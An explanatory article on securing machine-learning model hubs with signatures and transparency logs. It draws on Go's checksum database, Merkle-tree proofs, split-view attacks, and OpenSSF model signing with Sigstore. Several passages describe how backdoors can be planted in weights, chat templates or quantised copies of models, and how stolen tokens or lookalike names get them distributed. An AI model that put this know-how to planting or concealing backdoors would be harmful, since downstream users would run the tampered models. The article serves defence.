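# Signing and public change logs for machine-learning model hubs

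## Model hubs, and what signatures and logs can record

A model hub is a public platform where people upload and download trained machine-learning models. Hugging Face is the largest. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, also lists Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo. Adapting a finished model costs far less than training one, which is why many people begin with a file that somebody else made. Most of them cannot check who made it or whether anyone has changed it since.

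Software distributors have had the same problem for decades, and two of their tools also work for models. A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. A transparency log is a public list that nobody can rewrite without being noticed. Whether hubs should apply both by default depends on what each can record about a model, which is less than people often assume.

### What a hub stores, and how much of it

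A model on a hub is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and can range from gigabytes to terabytes. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered units that the model processes, and the chat template is a short script that wraps each conversation in the markers used in the model's training. Some folders also contain code that runs on the user's machine. For signing and logging, the small files matter as much as the large ones, because editing the chat template can change what a model does even if the weights stay identical.

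Hugging Face keeps these folders in Git repositories. Git is a version-control system that records every change as a "commit", so each repository contains its own history. Model weights are too large for Git to handle well, so the repository holds small pointer files and the weights are stored separately. The company also offers Storage Buckets, which have no version history and allow users to overwrite their contents.

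Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. At the end of 2025 the count was a little over 2.26 million, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*. NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company, says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. Uploads arrive faster than any staff could inspect them. In the first ten months of 2026, users created about 2 million new repositories (models, datasets and small applications), or roughly 6,600 a day. In September, about one in seven came from client software labelled as an AI agent. Both figures come from Hugging Face's half-yearly review, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

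### Six links from training to use

A chain of custody is a checkable record of who held or changed a file at each step. Suppose a laboratory releases a language model and a company downloads it to answer customers' questions. The model goes through six steps on the way, and someone can interfere at each.

1. In training, the laboratory runs its code over a dataset and obtains the weights. Anyone who can alter the data, the code or the run itself changes the model before there is a finished file to protect. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run.
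2. On the publisher's machine, the finished folder waits for release. A colleague or intruder with write access can edit the weights, or edit the file that defines the architecture so as to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only particular inputs trigger.
3. During upload, the hub recognises the publisher by an account or an access token. A thief who has the token can upload a modified version under the publisher's name. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens in 2023.
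4. In hub storage, an insider or an intruder can replace the file while its name stays the same.
5. During download, the company's computer asks for a model by name and accepts the bytes that come back. Whoever controls the hub or the connection can send this one customer an altered copy while everyone else receives the genuine one.
6. At loading, a program reads the folder from the local disk into memory. Someone with access to that disk can swap the chat template after the download finished. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, also let a file run code as soon as a program opens it.

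*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) discusses both the ByteDance case and the leaked tokens, and is the fullest argument so far for signing models on hubs. It adapts a scheme of eight attack points from ordinary software. In the slides presented with the paper, five of the eight lie in or before training, and the last three are the upload of a modified model, the compromise of the hub and the use of a compromised model. The paper's signing proposal addresses the modified upload and the compromised hub. The six links above divide the later stages more finely because a hub can act there.

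A model often changes hands more than once. Google's announcement of the first stable version of a model-signing library describes three stages that different teams or companies usually handle: one trains a large general model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. Each handover can go through a hub. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that automated pipelines now fetch and combine many of these parts, so there may be no person at the handover to notice something odd.

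A signature can reveal changes made to a model between signing and checking. If the laboratory signs at the end of training and the company checks just before loading, the signature covers everything in between. If the laboratory instead signs at upload and the company checks when the download finishes, the check won't detect earlier edits on the laboratory's machine or later edits on the company's disk. Google therefore recommends signing during training and checking again at each use, including upload to a hub, deployment and any further training. Google makes this conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy, which a signature cannot ensure.

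### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one byte produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files match. For a folder, the publisher hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.

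The computer has to read every byte of a model to hash it, which takes a while with large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing took under a second for a 14-gigabyte model and about 32 minutes for a 2.3-terabyte model. Signing added around half a second.

A hash alone offers little protection if it comes from the same place as the file, because an intruder there can replace both. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that the publisher hands out. Signing software uses the private key and the hash of the manifest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the hash. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key.

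The user still needs to know whose public key it is. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given name. These authorities can fail. In 2011 attackers broke into one called DigiNotar, and the breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue for websites.

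Guarding a private key for many years is also a burden. Publishers can avoid it by using OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. When a publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, the provider can issue an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement that the bearer controls a particular account. A certificate authority can accept the token and issue a certificate for a temporary key. In Sigstore, the signing system that Meiklejohn and colleagues build on, the certificate expires after about ten minutes, and the publisher can then discard the key. Users no longer have to trust the publisher to protect a key file, but they do have to trust the identity provider and the security of the publisher's login.

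The hub could be that identity provider. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest this because publishers already have to log in to the hub, so signing could happen without extra effort. However, an intruder with deep enough control of the hub could issue tokens in any publisher's name, and the resulting signatures would pass every check. This arrangement is a form of hub signing, in which the hub signs with its own key or relies on the uploader's hub account. In publisher signing, the publisher uses a key or identity that the hub does not control. Hub signing is much easier to switch on for millions of models, but publisher signatures remain useful evidence of a model's origin after a break-in at the hub.

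### What a log adds

A signature can be valid even if the publisher never meant to make it, for instance if somebody stole the publisher's login. A transparency log is a public, append-only list. If it records every signing event, the publisher can search it for signatures they did not intend. Certificate Transparency works this way for website certificates. A logged certificate is not necessarily good, but the website's owner has a chance to find a bad one and act.

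Meiklejohn and colleagues claim the same benefit for models, provided that publishers watch the log. This condition is hard to meet on a hub with millions of repositories, many of them hobby projects that nobody maintains. A large laboratory can assign a person or a program to watch the log, but a student who uploaded one model two years ago probably will not check it.

The log also helps guard against "split-view" attacks, in which a single customer is given an altered copy of a model. If everyone consults the same list, they can confirm that a given version has the same hash for all of them. However, the log's operator could try to show different lists to different people, and catching that takes further checks by outside parties. Google's announcement is therefore too strong in calling these attacks impossible once signatures are in a public log.

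Signatures and logs make a model *tamper-evident*, meaning that a check can detect changes to it. They do not make it *immutable*, or impossible to change, because a publisher can still upload a new version and an intruder can still overwrite a file. A log also does not preserve the model. Its entries contain hashes and signatures, while the weights stay on the hub. If someone deletes the model, the log is still evidence that a file with that hash once existed, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.

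### Four claims behind the word "verified"

Someone who calls a model "verified" may mean that the file is unchanged, that it came from a certain account, that somebody produced it in a certain way, or that it is safe to run.

Signatures are best at showing that a file has not changed since it was signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the check as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". That is true only if nobody altered the folder before the creators signed it, and only for the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but leaving templates and configuration files open to later edits, which its attack exploits. The attack fails when the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user checks it at the time of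 use.

A signature with a certificate also supports the claim about origin by identifying an account. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies, who pointed out that trust in a developer does not extend to the developer's account, since an attacker can take the account over. An impostor who registers a name close to a famous one can also produce a valid signature. AI agents create a noticeable share of new repositories, so an account's signature does not necessarily mean that a person looked at the upload. Here the log helps the real owner more than the downloader, because the owner is the one who can recognise a false entry.

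Establishing how somebody produced the file is harder. A publisher can attach an attestation, a signed statement about the file, such as which data went into it or which automated job built it. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. Rahman and colleagues report the concern that producers can fabricate statements about their own processes. An attestation is more credible when it comes from an independent build service that monitored the job, though the user then has to trust the service.

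*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the clearest case. Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which is stored at lower numerical precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. A third party usually makes the copy, and a dishonest one can plant a backdoor in it and still sign it validly. Checking that the copy is faithful requires repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing the hashes. Almost no one can repeat an entire training run, however. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a training run was correct, which would spare users the repetition, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none in 2025 that were practical for large models.

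Neither signatures nor logs directly show whether a model is safe. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that a signature by itself gives the user no information about what a model does. The same limit applies to ordinary software. In March 2024, a developer accidentally discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that Linux systems use widely. The attacker had spent a long time becoming a trusted maintainer, so a signature on that release would have been genuine and would have come from the right account. The practitioners at the summit knew of no reliable automated test for malicious changes, and one compared the task to the halting problem, which mathematicians have proved that no general program can solve. Signatures and logs help once someone has found a bad model by other means, because investigators can then identify every copy by its hash and trace which account released it.

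### Three proposals that hubs can adopt separately

Proposals for hubs tend to arrive as a package, but signing by default, logging every change and exposing verification are separate decisions.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose signing by default, in which the hub's upload tool creates a signature unless the publisher declines. They propose this partly because few publishers on Hugging Face or on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, have signed when signing is optional. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, requires a signature for every release, but it uses an older signing scheme that has no transparency log.

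A hub could also log every change without asking publishers to sign anything. It would add the hash of each new version to a public list, perhaps along with deletions and changes of ownership. Users could then check that they had received the same file as everyone else, and if a file were silently replaced in hub storage, its hash would no longer match the list. The log would not tell users anything new about who made a model.

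A hub exposes verification so that people use the evidence. It might show a model's signature on its page, and its download tool might check the files automatically and stop when something does not match. Without a signature or a log, such a check can only compare the file with the hub's own hash, which catches a damaged download but does little against an intruder who controls the hub. Signatures can also exist without automatic checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but the systems that download and run models still leave the check to be done by hand. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a "verified" badge as another option. The hub does the checking and the user has to trust the result, so a badge is only as reliable as the hub's own security, and the hub would need to explain which of the four claims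 it covers.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider three arguments against acting now: other problems with open models are more urgent, the tools are still changing too fast, and any workable scheme would be too burdensome. They reply that hubs can adopt signing before machine-learning frameworks settle, and that their timings show the burden to be modest. The timings do seem to answer the worry about computing time, at least for all but the largest models. They are little help in judging the difficulties for people, such as publishers who lose access to an identity or users who click past a failed check.

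## Go's checksum database: a public log checked by default

Since 2019, the Go programming language's standard tool has by default compared new downloads with a public log, the Go checksum database, and it stops if they do not match. Publishers do not sign their code. The database is the closest working example of a check that a model hub could turn on for everyone.

Go programmers share code as modules, which are folders of source files with a version number such as v1.2.3. A program may use dozens of modules by strangers, who keep them on GitHub or their own servers. Someone who adds a module is in much the same position as someone who downloads a model.

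### The same code for everyone

*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), the database's design document, explains that before the database existed, the `go` command, which downloads modules and builds programs, accepted the code it received as correct. Anyone who intercepted the connection, broke into the server or controlled the module could supply different code the next day under the same version number. Reviewing a module was therefore of little use, because a colleague who downloaded the same version might get different code.

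Go already had a partial remedy in `go.sum`, a file in each project where the `go` command writes the hash of every module the project uses. Later downloads must match those hashes, but the first download has nothing to match. If it is malicious, `go.sum` records the hash of the malicious code.

Cox and Valsorda's answer was in effect a single `go.sum` file for all public Go code. They defined a correct download as the same code that everyone else downloads. They deliberately left authorship out of this definition. Attackers could have stolen individual authors' keys, and Cox and Valsorda did not want even the author to be able to change a version after release.

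When a programmer adds a new module, the check goes roughly as follows.

1. The `go` command downloads the module, normally from a mirror that Google runs, and calculates its hash.
2. It asks the database for the entry on that module and version.
3. If nobody has asked about this version before, the database server fetches the module itself, hashes it and appends an entry to the log.
4. The server replies with the entry and a signed summary of the whole log. The `go` command confirms that the entry is in the log and that the log still contains everything it contained last time.
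5. If the two hashes match, the `go` command writes the hash into `go.sum` and continues. If they differ, or if the database gives no answer, it stops.

Go stops when the database doesn't answer, because otherwise an attacker could defeat the check by blocking traffic to the database. According to the Go project's service page, the check has been on by default since Go 1.13. It runs unless programmers turn it off or exempt particular modules.

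Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that the checksum database is far more practical than asking authors to manage keys, and about as secure, since authors can compare the logged hash with the code they wrote. However, it is only about as secure as signing for authors who make that check. If someone steals an author's account and releases a new version, the log records it like any other release.

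Cox and Valsorda also explain why they did not use a trusted server that signs a certificate for each module version. An intruder on that server could sign a malicious version and send it to one victim, and nobody else would see the certificate. Having several servers vote on each version would make a break-in harder, but a successful break-in would still leave no public trace. A hub that signs uploads with its own key and keeps no public log has the same weakness as the single signing server.

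### A tree of eight entries

Users can check one entry in Go's log without downloading the whole log because it uses a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces a list of any length to one hash. The method comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. Go's *tlog* (2026), the software package behind the database, produces proofs that are compatible with Certificate Transparency.

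Suppose a log has eight entries, each with the name, version and hashes of one module. The operator builds the tree from the bottom up.

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair. Joining h1 and h2 gives h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
3. Do the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash those two together. The result is the root.

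```
                      root
               /               \
          h1234                 h5678
         /     \               /     \
      h12       h34         h56       h78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

A change to any entry changes its hash, then the hash above it, and so on up to the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

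An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. Suppose a user has entry 3 and the checkpoint, and the operator sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The user hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the signed root in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

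A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the user last checked the log when it had six entries, and their computer saved the root, which was the hash of h1234 and h56 together. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The user first combines h1234 with h56, which must reproduce the old root. Then the user combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new root, which must match the new checkpoint. If the operator had altered entry 2 since the last check, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 could pass both tests.

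Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. With *n* entries, the proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Cox and Valsorda estimated in 2019 that there were about 3 million module versions. The base-2 logarithm of 3 million is about 21.5, so a proof takes about 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes. By February 2026 the log had grown to 50,138,204 entries, according to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, and a proof needed 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. A log with one entry for each of the roughly 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would need 22 hashes per proof.

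The `go` command downloads "tiles", which are fixed blocks of hashes from the tree, and assembles proofs itself instead of requesting a proof for each entry. Other servers can easily store tiles and pass them on. Tiles also give a dishonest operator less information about who is asking, which makes it harder to show a chosen user a different version of the log, an attack that Merkle trees do not prevent.

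### When the operator keeps two lists

Both kinds of proof refer to a checkpoint, but neither shows that other people received the same one. An operator can therefore show different histories to different users, which is called a split view. Suppose an intruder has the log's signing key and wants to give one bank a malicious version of the module in entry 8. The intruder builds a second tree with the same first seven entries and a different eighth, then signs its root. The bank receives this root and a valid inclusion proof, while everyone else receives the first root. The consistency proofs also pass because both trees extend the same seven entries.

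The bank's `go` command remembers the last checkpoint it saw, even when somebody clears its other stored files. If the bank receives a checkpoint from the public tree, the consistency check fails and the build stops. The bank then has two contradictory signed checkpoints, which is proof that anyone can verify. So the intruder has to recognise the bank every time it connects, and must never show the second tree to anybody else. Cox and Valsorda point out that this is harder when users reach the database through proxies (intermediate servers) that different organisations run. Still, detection depends on the intruder making a mistake, and an intruder who needs the bank's computers for only one afternoon may finish before making one.

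Users can also compare the checkpoints they have received, a practice called gossip. Source Spotter, an independent service that audits the Go database, lets anyone upload the checkpoint stored on their computer to check whether it is consistent with the public log. This takes a one-line command, but users have to think to run it.

Witnesses remove that step. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's checkpoint only after a consistency proof shows that it extends the last one the witness signed. If the intruder took the bank's tree to a witness that had already signed the public one, no such proof would exist and the witness would refuse. Client software can reject any checkpoint that lacks enough countersignatures. The work is light because a witness has to store only the latest checkpoint from each log.

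In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a small log that requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses, and finds that collecting them adds less than a second. Two of three is enough because any two pairs of witnesses share a member, who would have to sign both of two conflicting histories. If clients instead accept any three of ten witnesses, an operator could get three honest witnesses to sign one history and the other seven to sign another. Valsorda recommends that the log's auditors require signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any group of eight overlaps with any group of three. Volunteers and companies now run public witnesses that new logs can use for free. Go's 2019 design had no witnesses and relied on the client's stored record of the log, the proxies and outside auditors.

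Witnesses check that a log has only grown, not what its entries contain, so they would countersign a log full of malware. Monitors look for bad entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do some of the checks and then believe the whole log is verified.

The best monitor of a log entry is usually the person it concerns. Through Certificate Transparency, for example, Google employees found that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued certificates for two Google subdomains that Google had not requested. For Go modules, services such as gopherwatch email authors when a new version of their modules appears in the log.

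Other checks need no knowledge of the module. Source Spotter, which has been running since 2020 according to agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), looks for any version logged with two different hashes. In February 2026, its public lists of duplicate entries and contradictory checkpoints were both empty. The empty list of duplicates is good evidence because Source Spotter reads every entry. The empty list of contradictory checkpoints is weaker evidence because a split view aimed at one victim would appear there only if somebody submitted the victim's checkpoint.

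Source Spotter also rebuilds Go's own compiler and tools from source and compares the results with the hashes in the log. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 packages since Go 1.21.0. Rebuilding adds evidence that the program came from the published source code, while the log alone could show only that everybody received the same program.

### Mistakes in the checking software

Two releases in 2026 showed that the database's protection depends on the client checking its replies correctly. Go's May 2026 security announcement describes a flaw in the `go` command, which checked that any hash in the database's reply matched the download but didn't check that the reply contained a hash for the module. A proxy that passed on the database's replies could therefore send an empty one, and the `go` command would accept the download.

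Go's announcement of August 2026 describes another flaw, fixed that month, that let a malicious proxy forge up to two tiles and so serve code that nobody could detect by examining the log. A related flaw disclosed the same day, OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026), let a dishonest database and proxy do this together.

The flaws mattered mainly to people who used an untrusted proxy, which is the situation the database is meant to guard against. When a check runs by default, any bug in it reaches everyone who relies on it. The Go team was able to publish commands that delete the stored hashes and check every module again, so users could find out whether they had been affected. A hub that built automatic checks into its download tool would need a similar way to recheck old downloads, which takes longer when each one is hundreds of gigabytes.

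### The fake BoltDB module

BoltDB is a Go database module at `boltdb/bolt` on GitHub, and 8,367 other packages depend on it. In 2021 an attacker created a lookalike at `boltdb-go/bolt` with a backdoor that let them run commands on any computer that used it. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reconstructs what followed.

The attacker published the malicious code as version 1.3.1. Google's mirror fetched it in November 2021 and kept a copy. The attacker then moved the version label on GitHub to clean code from the real BoltDB. After that, people who inspected the GitHub page saw nothing wrong, but the `go` command still installed the backdoored copy from the mirror. This went on for more than three years, until Boychenko's company, Socket, disclosed it in February 2025.

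Boychenko says the attack exploited the mirror's cache. Valsorda disagrees and blames GitHub's web page, which displays whatever the version label currently points to without comparing it with the log, so reviewers were reading code that Go had never delivered to anyone. Valsorda's account seems to better explain why reviewers missed the backdoor, since they would have found it in the mirror's copy. The mirror's cache does explain why the malicious copy could still be installed after the attacker had cleaned up the repository.

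The log worked as designed. It recorded the hash of the first version that anyone requested, and all users received that version. If the attacker had instead released clean code and replaced it with the backdoor later, the `go` command would have detected the mismatch and stopped. But the log was not designed to guarantee that the first version was safe, and its entries are permanent even when the code they record is malicious.

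The one public clue was that the code on GitHub no longer matched the logged hash after the attacker moved the label. A monitor that downloaded the code again could have spotted the difference, but Go's usual audits do not do this, and Google lists this check among those its audit tool does not perform. By early 2026 Go's developers were working on a command that compares a local copy of a repository with the log.

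*Typosquat Supply Chain Attack Targets Go Developers* reports that Google has since said the module is gone from the mirror and from GitHub. Go's vulnerability list now includes the module. The malicious version's hash is still in the log, so warnings have to come from somewhere else. A module's author can "retract" a faulty version by publishing a newer one that marks it as bad, and the `go` command then hides the faulty version, but a malicious author has no reason to do this. A model hub with a permanent log would need its own public list of bad revisions and a download tool that reads it.

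### What a model hub could copy

Recording hashes when they are first seen would suit a hub well. When a new revision of a repository arrived, the hub would log the repository's name, the commit hash and the hash of a manifest covering every file, with no extra work for publishers. It could do this immediately because it already has the files, whereas Go's server waits for the first request. The hub's download tool would check the log by default and stop on a mismatch, but programs that fetch files in other ways would need their own check.

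Go has the advantage that Google runs the log while other companies host the code, so an intruder who breaks into one cannot alter the other. A model hub would probably both store the models and write the log. An intruder could then change a file before the hub hashed it, and the hub would log the altered version as genuine. A publisher could discover this by comparing the logged hash with a hash of the original file on their own machine. Outside witnesses would also matter more for a hub than they do for Go, since no separate host would have its own copy of the history.

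Large files are a bigger problem for checking hashes than for storing the log. A log entry is short however large the model is. Cox and Valsorda estimate 200 bytes per entry, so 100 million entries would take up 20 gigabytes, less than many single models. But checking a hash means reading the whole file, a limitation that Valsorda notes even for Go's far smaller archives. An enthusiast can download and re-hash Go modules, but doing this for millions of models would take the resources of a large company. Outside monitors would therefore have to check only samples or the most popular repositories. Users with the largest models would also notice the delay from hashing. A manifest with a separate hash for each file helps because someone who needs only the tokenizer can check that file alone.

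Go's rule that a version never changes does not fit the way people use model hubs. They usually ask for a model by name and get the latest state of its main branch, which the publisher can update. A new hash under the same name may be an attack or just a corrected typo in the model's description. The log could treat each revision as fixed and separately record which revision the branch pointed to and when. Even then, an inclusion proof would show that a revision is in the log, but not that it is the newest. A dishonest hub could keep serving an old revision, with a valid proof, after the publisher had fixed a dangerous fault. Valsorda describes the same gap in Go's database, which has no efficient way to prove that a list of versions is complete. A design called Verifiable Indexes is meant to close this gap, and he expected it to be ready for use before the end of 2026.

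Logging private repositories could expose secrets, since an entry for a company's unreleased model would reveal that the model exists. Go excludes private modules, which programmers list in a setting. If they forget to list one, the lookup fails and the build stops, which alerts them to the mistake, but the module's name has already reached Google's server. A hub already records which repositories are private, so it could exclude them automatically and start logging each one when its owner makes it public. Until then, the log would not protect the company's own users.

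Anyone can see that a gated repository exists, but only people the publisher approves can download the model. The hub could log gated models like any others, and approved users could check their copies against the log. A monitor without access could look for duplicate or contradictory entries but could not confirm that the logged hashes matched the files.

Valsorda's keyserver offers a way to log sensitive names without publishing them. Its log replaces each email address with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate but that anyone can check with the matching public key. This prevents outsiders from working out the addresses by guessing, which they could do with ordinary hashes. If a person asks to leave, the operator stops answering queries about their address, and only somebody who saved an earlier answer can still link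 the remaining entries to them. A hub might use this method for private repositories, and possibly for some requests to delete personal data. However, nobody could then browse the log by name, and an outside monitor would have to ask the hub about each repository it wanted to watch.

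## The OpenSSF model signature and Sigstore

Go's checksum database can show that everyone received the same code, but not who wrote it. For models, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a signature format that ties a whole folder of files to a named signer. A free library, `model-signing`, creates and checks these signatures. By default it uses Sigstore, so publishers can sign by logging in to an account they already have.

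Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the library's first stable version in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025), published in June, presents the format as a standard that other software can adopt.

### Four layers in a signature file

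The signature is a separate file, usually named `model.sig`, stored beside the model, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. The library builds the signature's innermost layer first, then wraps the outer layers around it.

1. The manifest gives the path and hash of every file in the model.
2. An in-toto statement contains the manifest. In-toto is a general format for claims about software, and a label in the statement marks this claim as a model signature. The developers hope to add information from the model's documentation here later.
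3. A signed envelope contains the statement and the digital signature over it.
4. A Sigstore bundle contains the envelope and the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate and a proof that the signature is in a log.

One signature covers the whole manifest. An attacker therefore can't combine the weights from one signed release with the tokenizer from another and pass them off as a single model, even though the publisher signed both files.

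### A model with three files

Suppose a publisher signs a model with the following manifest. The hashes are invented and shortened.

```
config.json          3f9a...
tokenizer.json       b21c...
model.safetensors    77e0...
```

When a user checks the model, the library first confirms that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk, builds a second manifest and compares the two.

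| Event | What the library finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of `model.safetensors` changes | The file's hash is no longer 77e0... | Fails |
| Someone adds `chat_template.jinja` | The signed manifest doesn't list the file | Fails by default |
| Someone deletes `tokenizer.json` | A file in the signed manifest is missing | Fails |
| An attacker changes the weights and corrects the manifest to match | The hashes agree, but the signature doesn't fit the new manifest | Fails |
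| The publisher told the library to ignore `tokenizer.json` when signing, and someone edits it later | The library skips the file | Passes |

Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's version history, lists two additions in version 1.1.0 that affect these results. Users can now choose to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. This helps users who keep notes in the model's folder, but the check would then pass even if an attacker had added the chat template. The signature now records which paths the publisher ignored, and the library skips them automatically. Users no longer have to type the list, but someone who sees only that the check passed may not realise that the publisher left a file out.

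An earlier release, version 1.0.1, fixed a worse problem. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code even when the signature check had failed. An automated system that relied on that code would have loaded a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 also restored support for an experimental signature format from before version 1.0, including its bugs, because publishers had already used it for models in production.

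Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing package came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Its listing, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), labels it "Alpha", meaning early test software, but the developers call the format and main functions stable.

### From a login to a log entry

Sigstore began as a response to the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. Its two main services are a certificate authority named Fulcio and a transparency log named Rekor. The library uses both to sign a model.

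1. It asks the publisher to log in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues an OIDC token. An automated job can instead get a token from the platform that runs it, such as GitHub Actions.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and signs the publisher's identity with the private key, which proves that it holds that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio. Fulcio returns a short-lived certificate for the key.
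4. It signs the statement that contains the manifest.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
6. It saves the certificate, signature and proof in the bundle.

Users can still verify the model's signature years after the certificate has expired, because evidence from the log shows that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid.

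The check doesn't contact Sigstore, since the bundle contains everything it needs. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that it added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. The disadvantage is that, unlike the `go` command, the check doesn't compare the log's current state with an earlier one.

### The identity a user should expect

Anyone with a Google account can sign any model. Suppose an attacker downloads a laboratory's model, plants a backdoor in it and signs it from their own account. The signature is valid, the hashes match and the entry is in Rekor. Only the name on the certificate is wrong, and users can't notice that unless they know which name to expect.

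The user must give the library the signer's identity and the identity provider that confirmed it. The provider matters because a careless one might issue someone a token for another person's address. For the Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the identity and IBM's own login service as the provider. IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

For an automated job on GitHub, the identity is the path and branch of the file that defines the job. This can be more informative than a shared address like IBM's because it identifies a particular release process, whose instructions outsiders can read if the repository is public.

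Signing needs no settings, but Sigstore warns that checking a signature has "no sensible defaults". This makes it hard to automate checks on a hub. The `go` command can look up any module by name in one database, whereas a download tool for models would need a reliable list of which identity may sign for each repository. If the hub keeps that list, an intruder who controls the hub can replace the model, the signature and the expected identity together. Users are better protected if they get the identity from the publisher's own website, or if their software remembers it from an earlier release and warns them when it changes.

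*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, leaves users to decide whether they trust an identity before they check the signature. They can withdraw that trust later if the signer's claims turn out to be false. A company can make the decision once for all its staff. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The add-on inserts a signature check before a program starts, but only for programs that an administrator has labeled for checking.

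The signature also omits part of the chain of custody. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, both copies have identical signatures. Users can tell who signed the file, but not which registry delivered it or who held it in between.

### Keys and certificates without a public log

A publisher can use the OpenSSF format without Sigstore by signing with an ordinary private key, a key in a hardware security device or a certificate from a company's internal authority. The manifest and envelope stay the same, but these methods don't record the signature in a public log.

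Signing with an ordinary key suits a bank that trains models for its own use. It reveals nothing to outsiders and works without an internet connection. A Sigstore certificate contains the signer's identity, often an email address, and the public log keeps it permanently. To check signatures made with an ordinary key, the bank's computers need only the public key, which an administrator can install in advance.

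A thief who copies the bank's private key can make signatures that look exactly like the bank's, and the bank has no public list in which to find them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore for every training pipeline.

Since version 1.1.0, the library has worked with private copies of Sigstore, so a company can use short-lived certificates and a log without publishing anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues also considered Sigsum, where publishers keep their own keys but record each use in a public log. They chose Sigstore because it was mature and flexible in format. A hub could choose differently and still give publishers a record of how their names are used.

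### Watching Rekor for misuse

Suppose an employee at a laboratory signs a backdoored model with the laboratory's identity and sends it to one customer. The customer's signature check will pass. But if the employee used Sigstore, its log will contain an entry under the laboratory's name that matches no planned release, and a colleague can find it. The Sigstore project therefore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

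To monitor the signing log well, a laboratory needs a list of every identity it signs with, including those its automated jobs use, and a record of every release. An unexpected entry shows staff when someone signed something and includes a hash, but they may have to ask the customer for the file. Searching for the laboratory's exact identities won't find an impostor who signs from an account with a similar name.

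In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a monitor that publishers could run on GitHub Actions. For publishers who won't run one, a hub could send an email whenever a new signature appears in their name, much as gopherwatch does for Go modules. An intruder who controlled the hub could suppress those emails, so an outside service would be safer.

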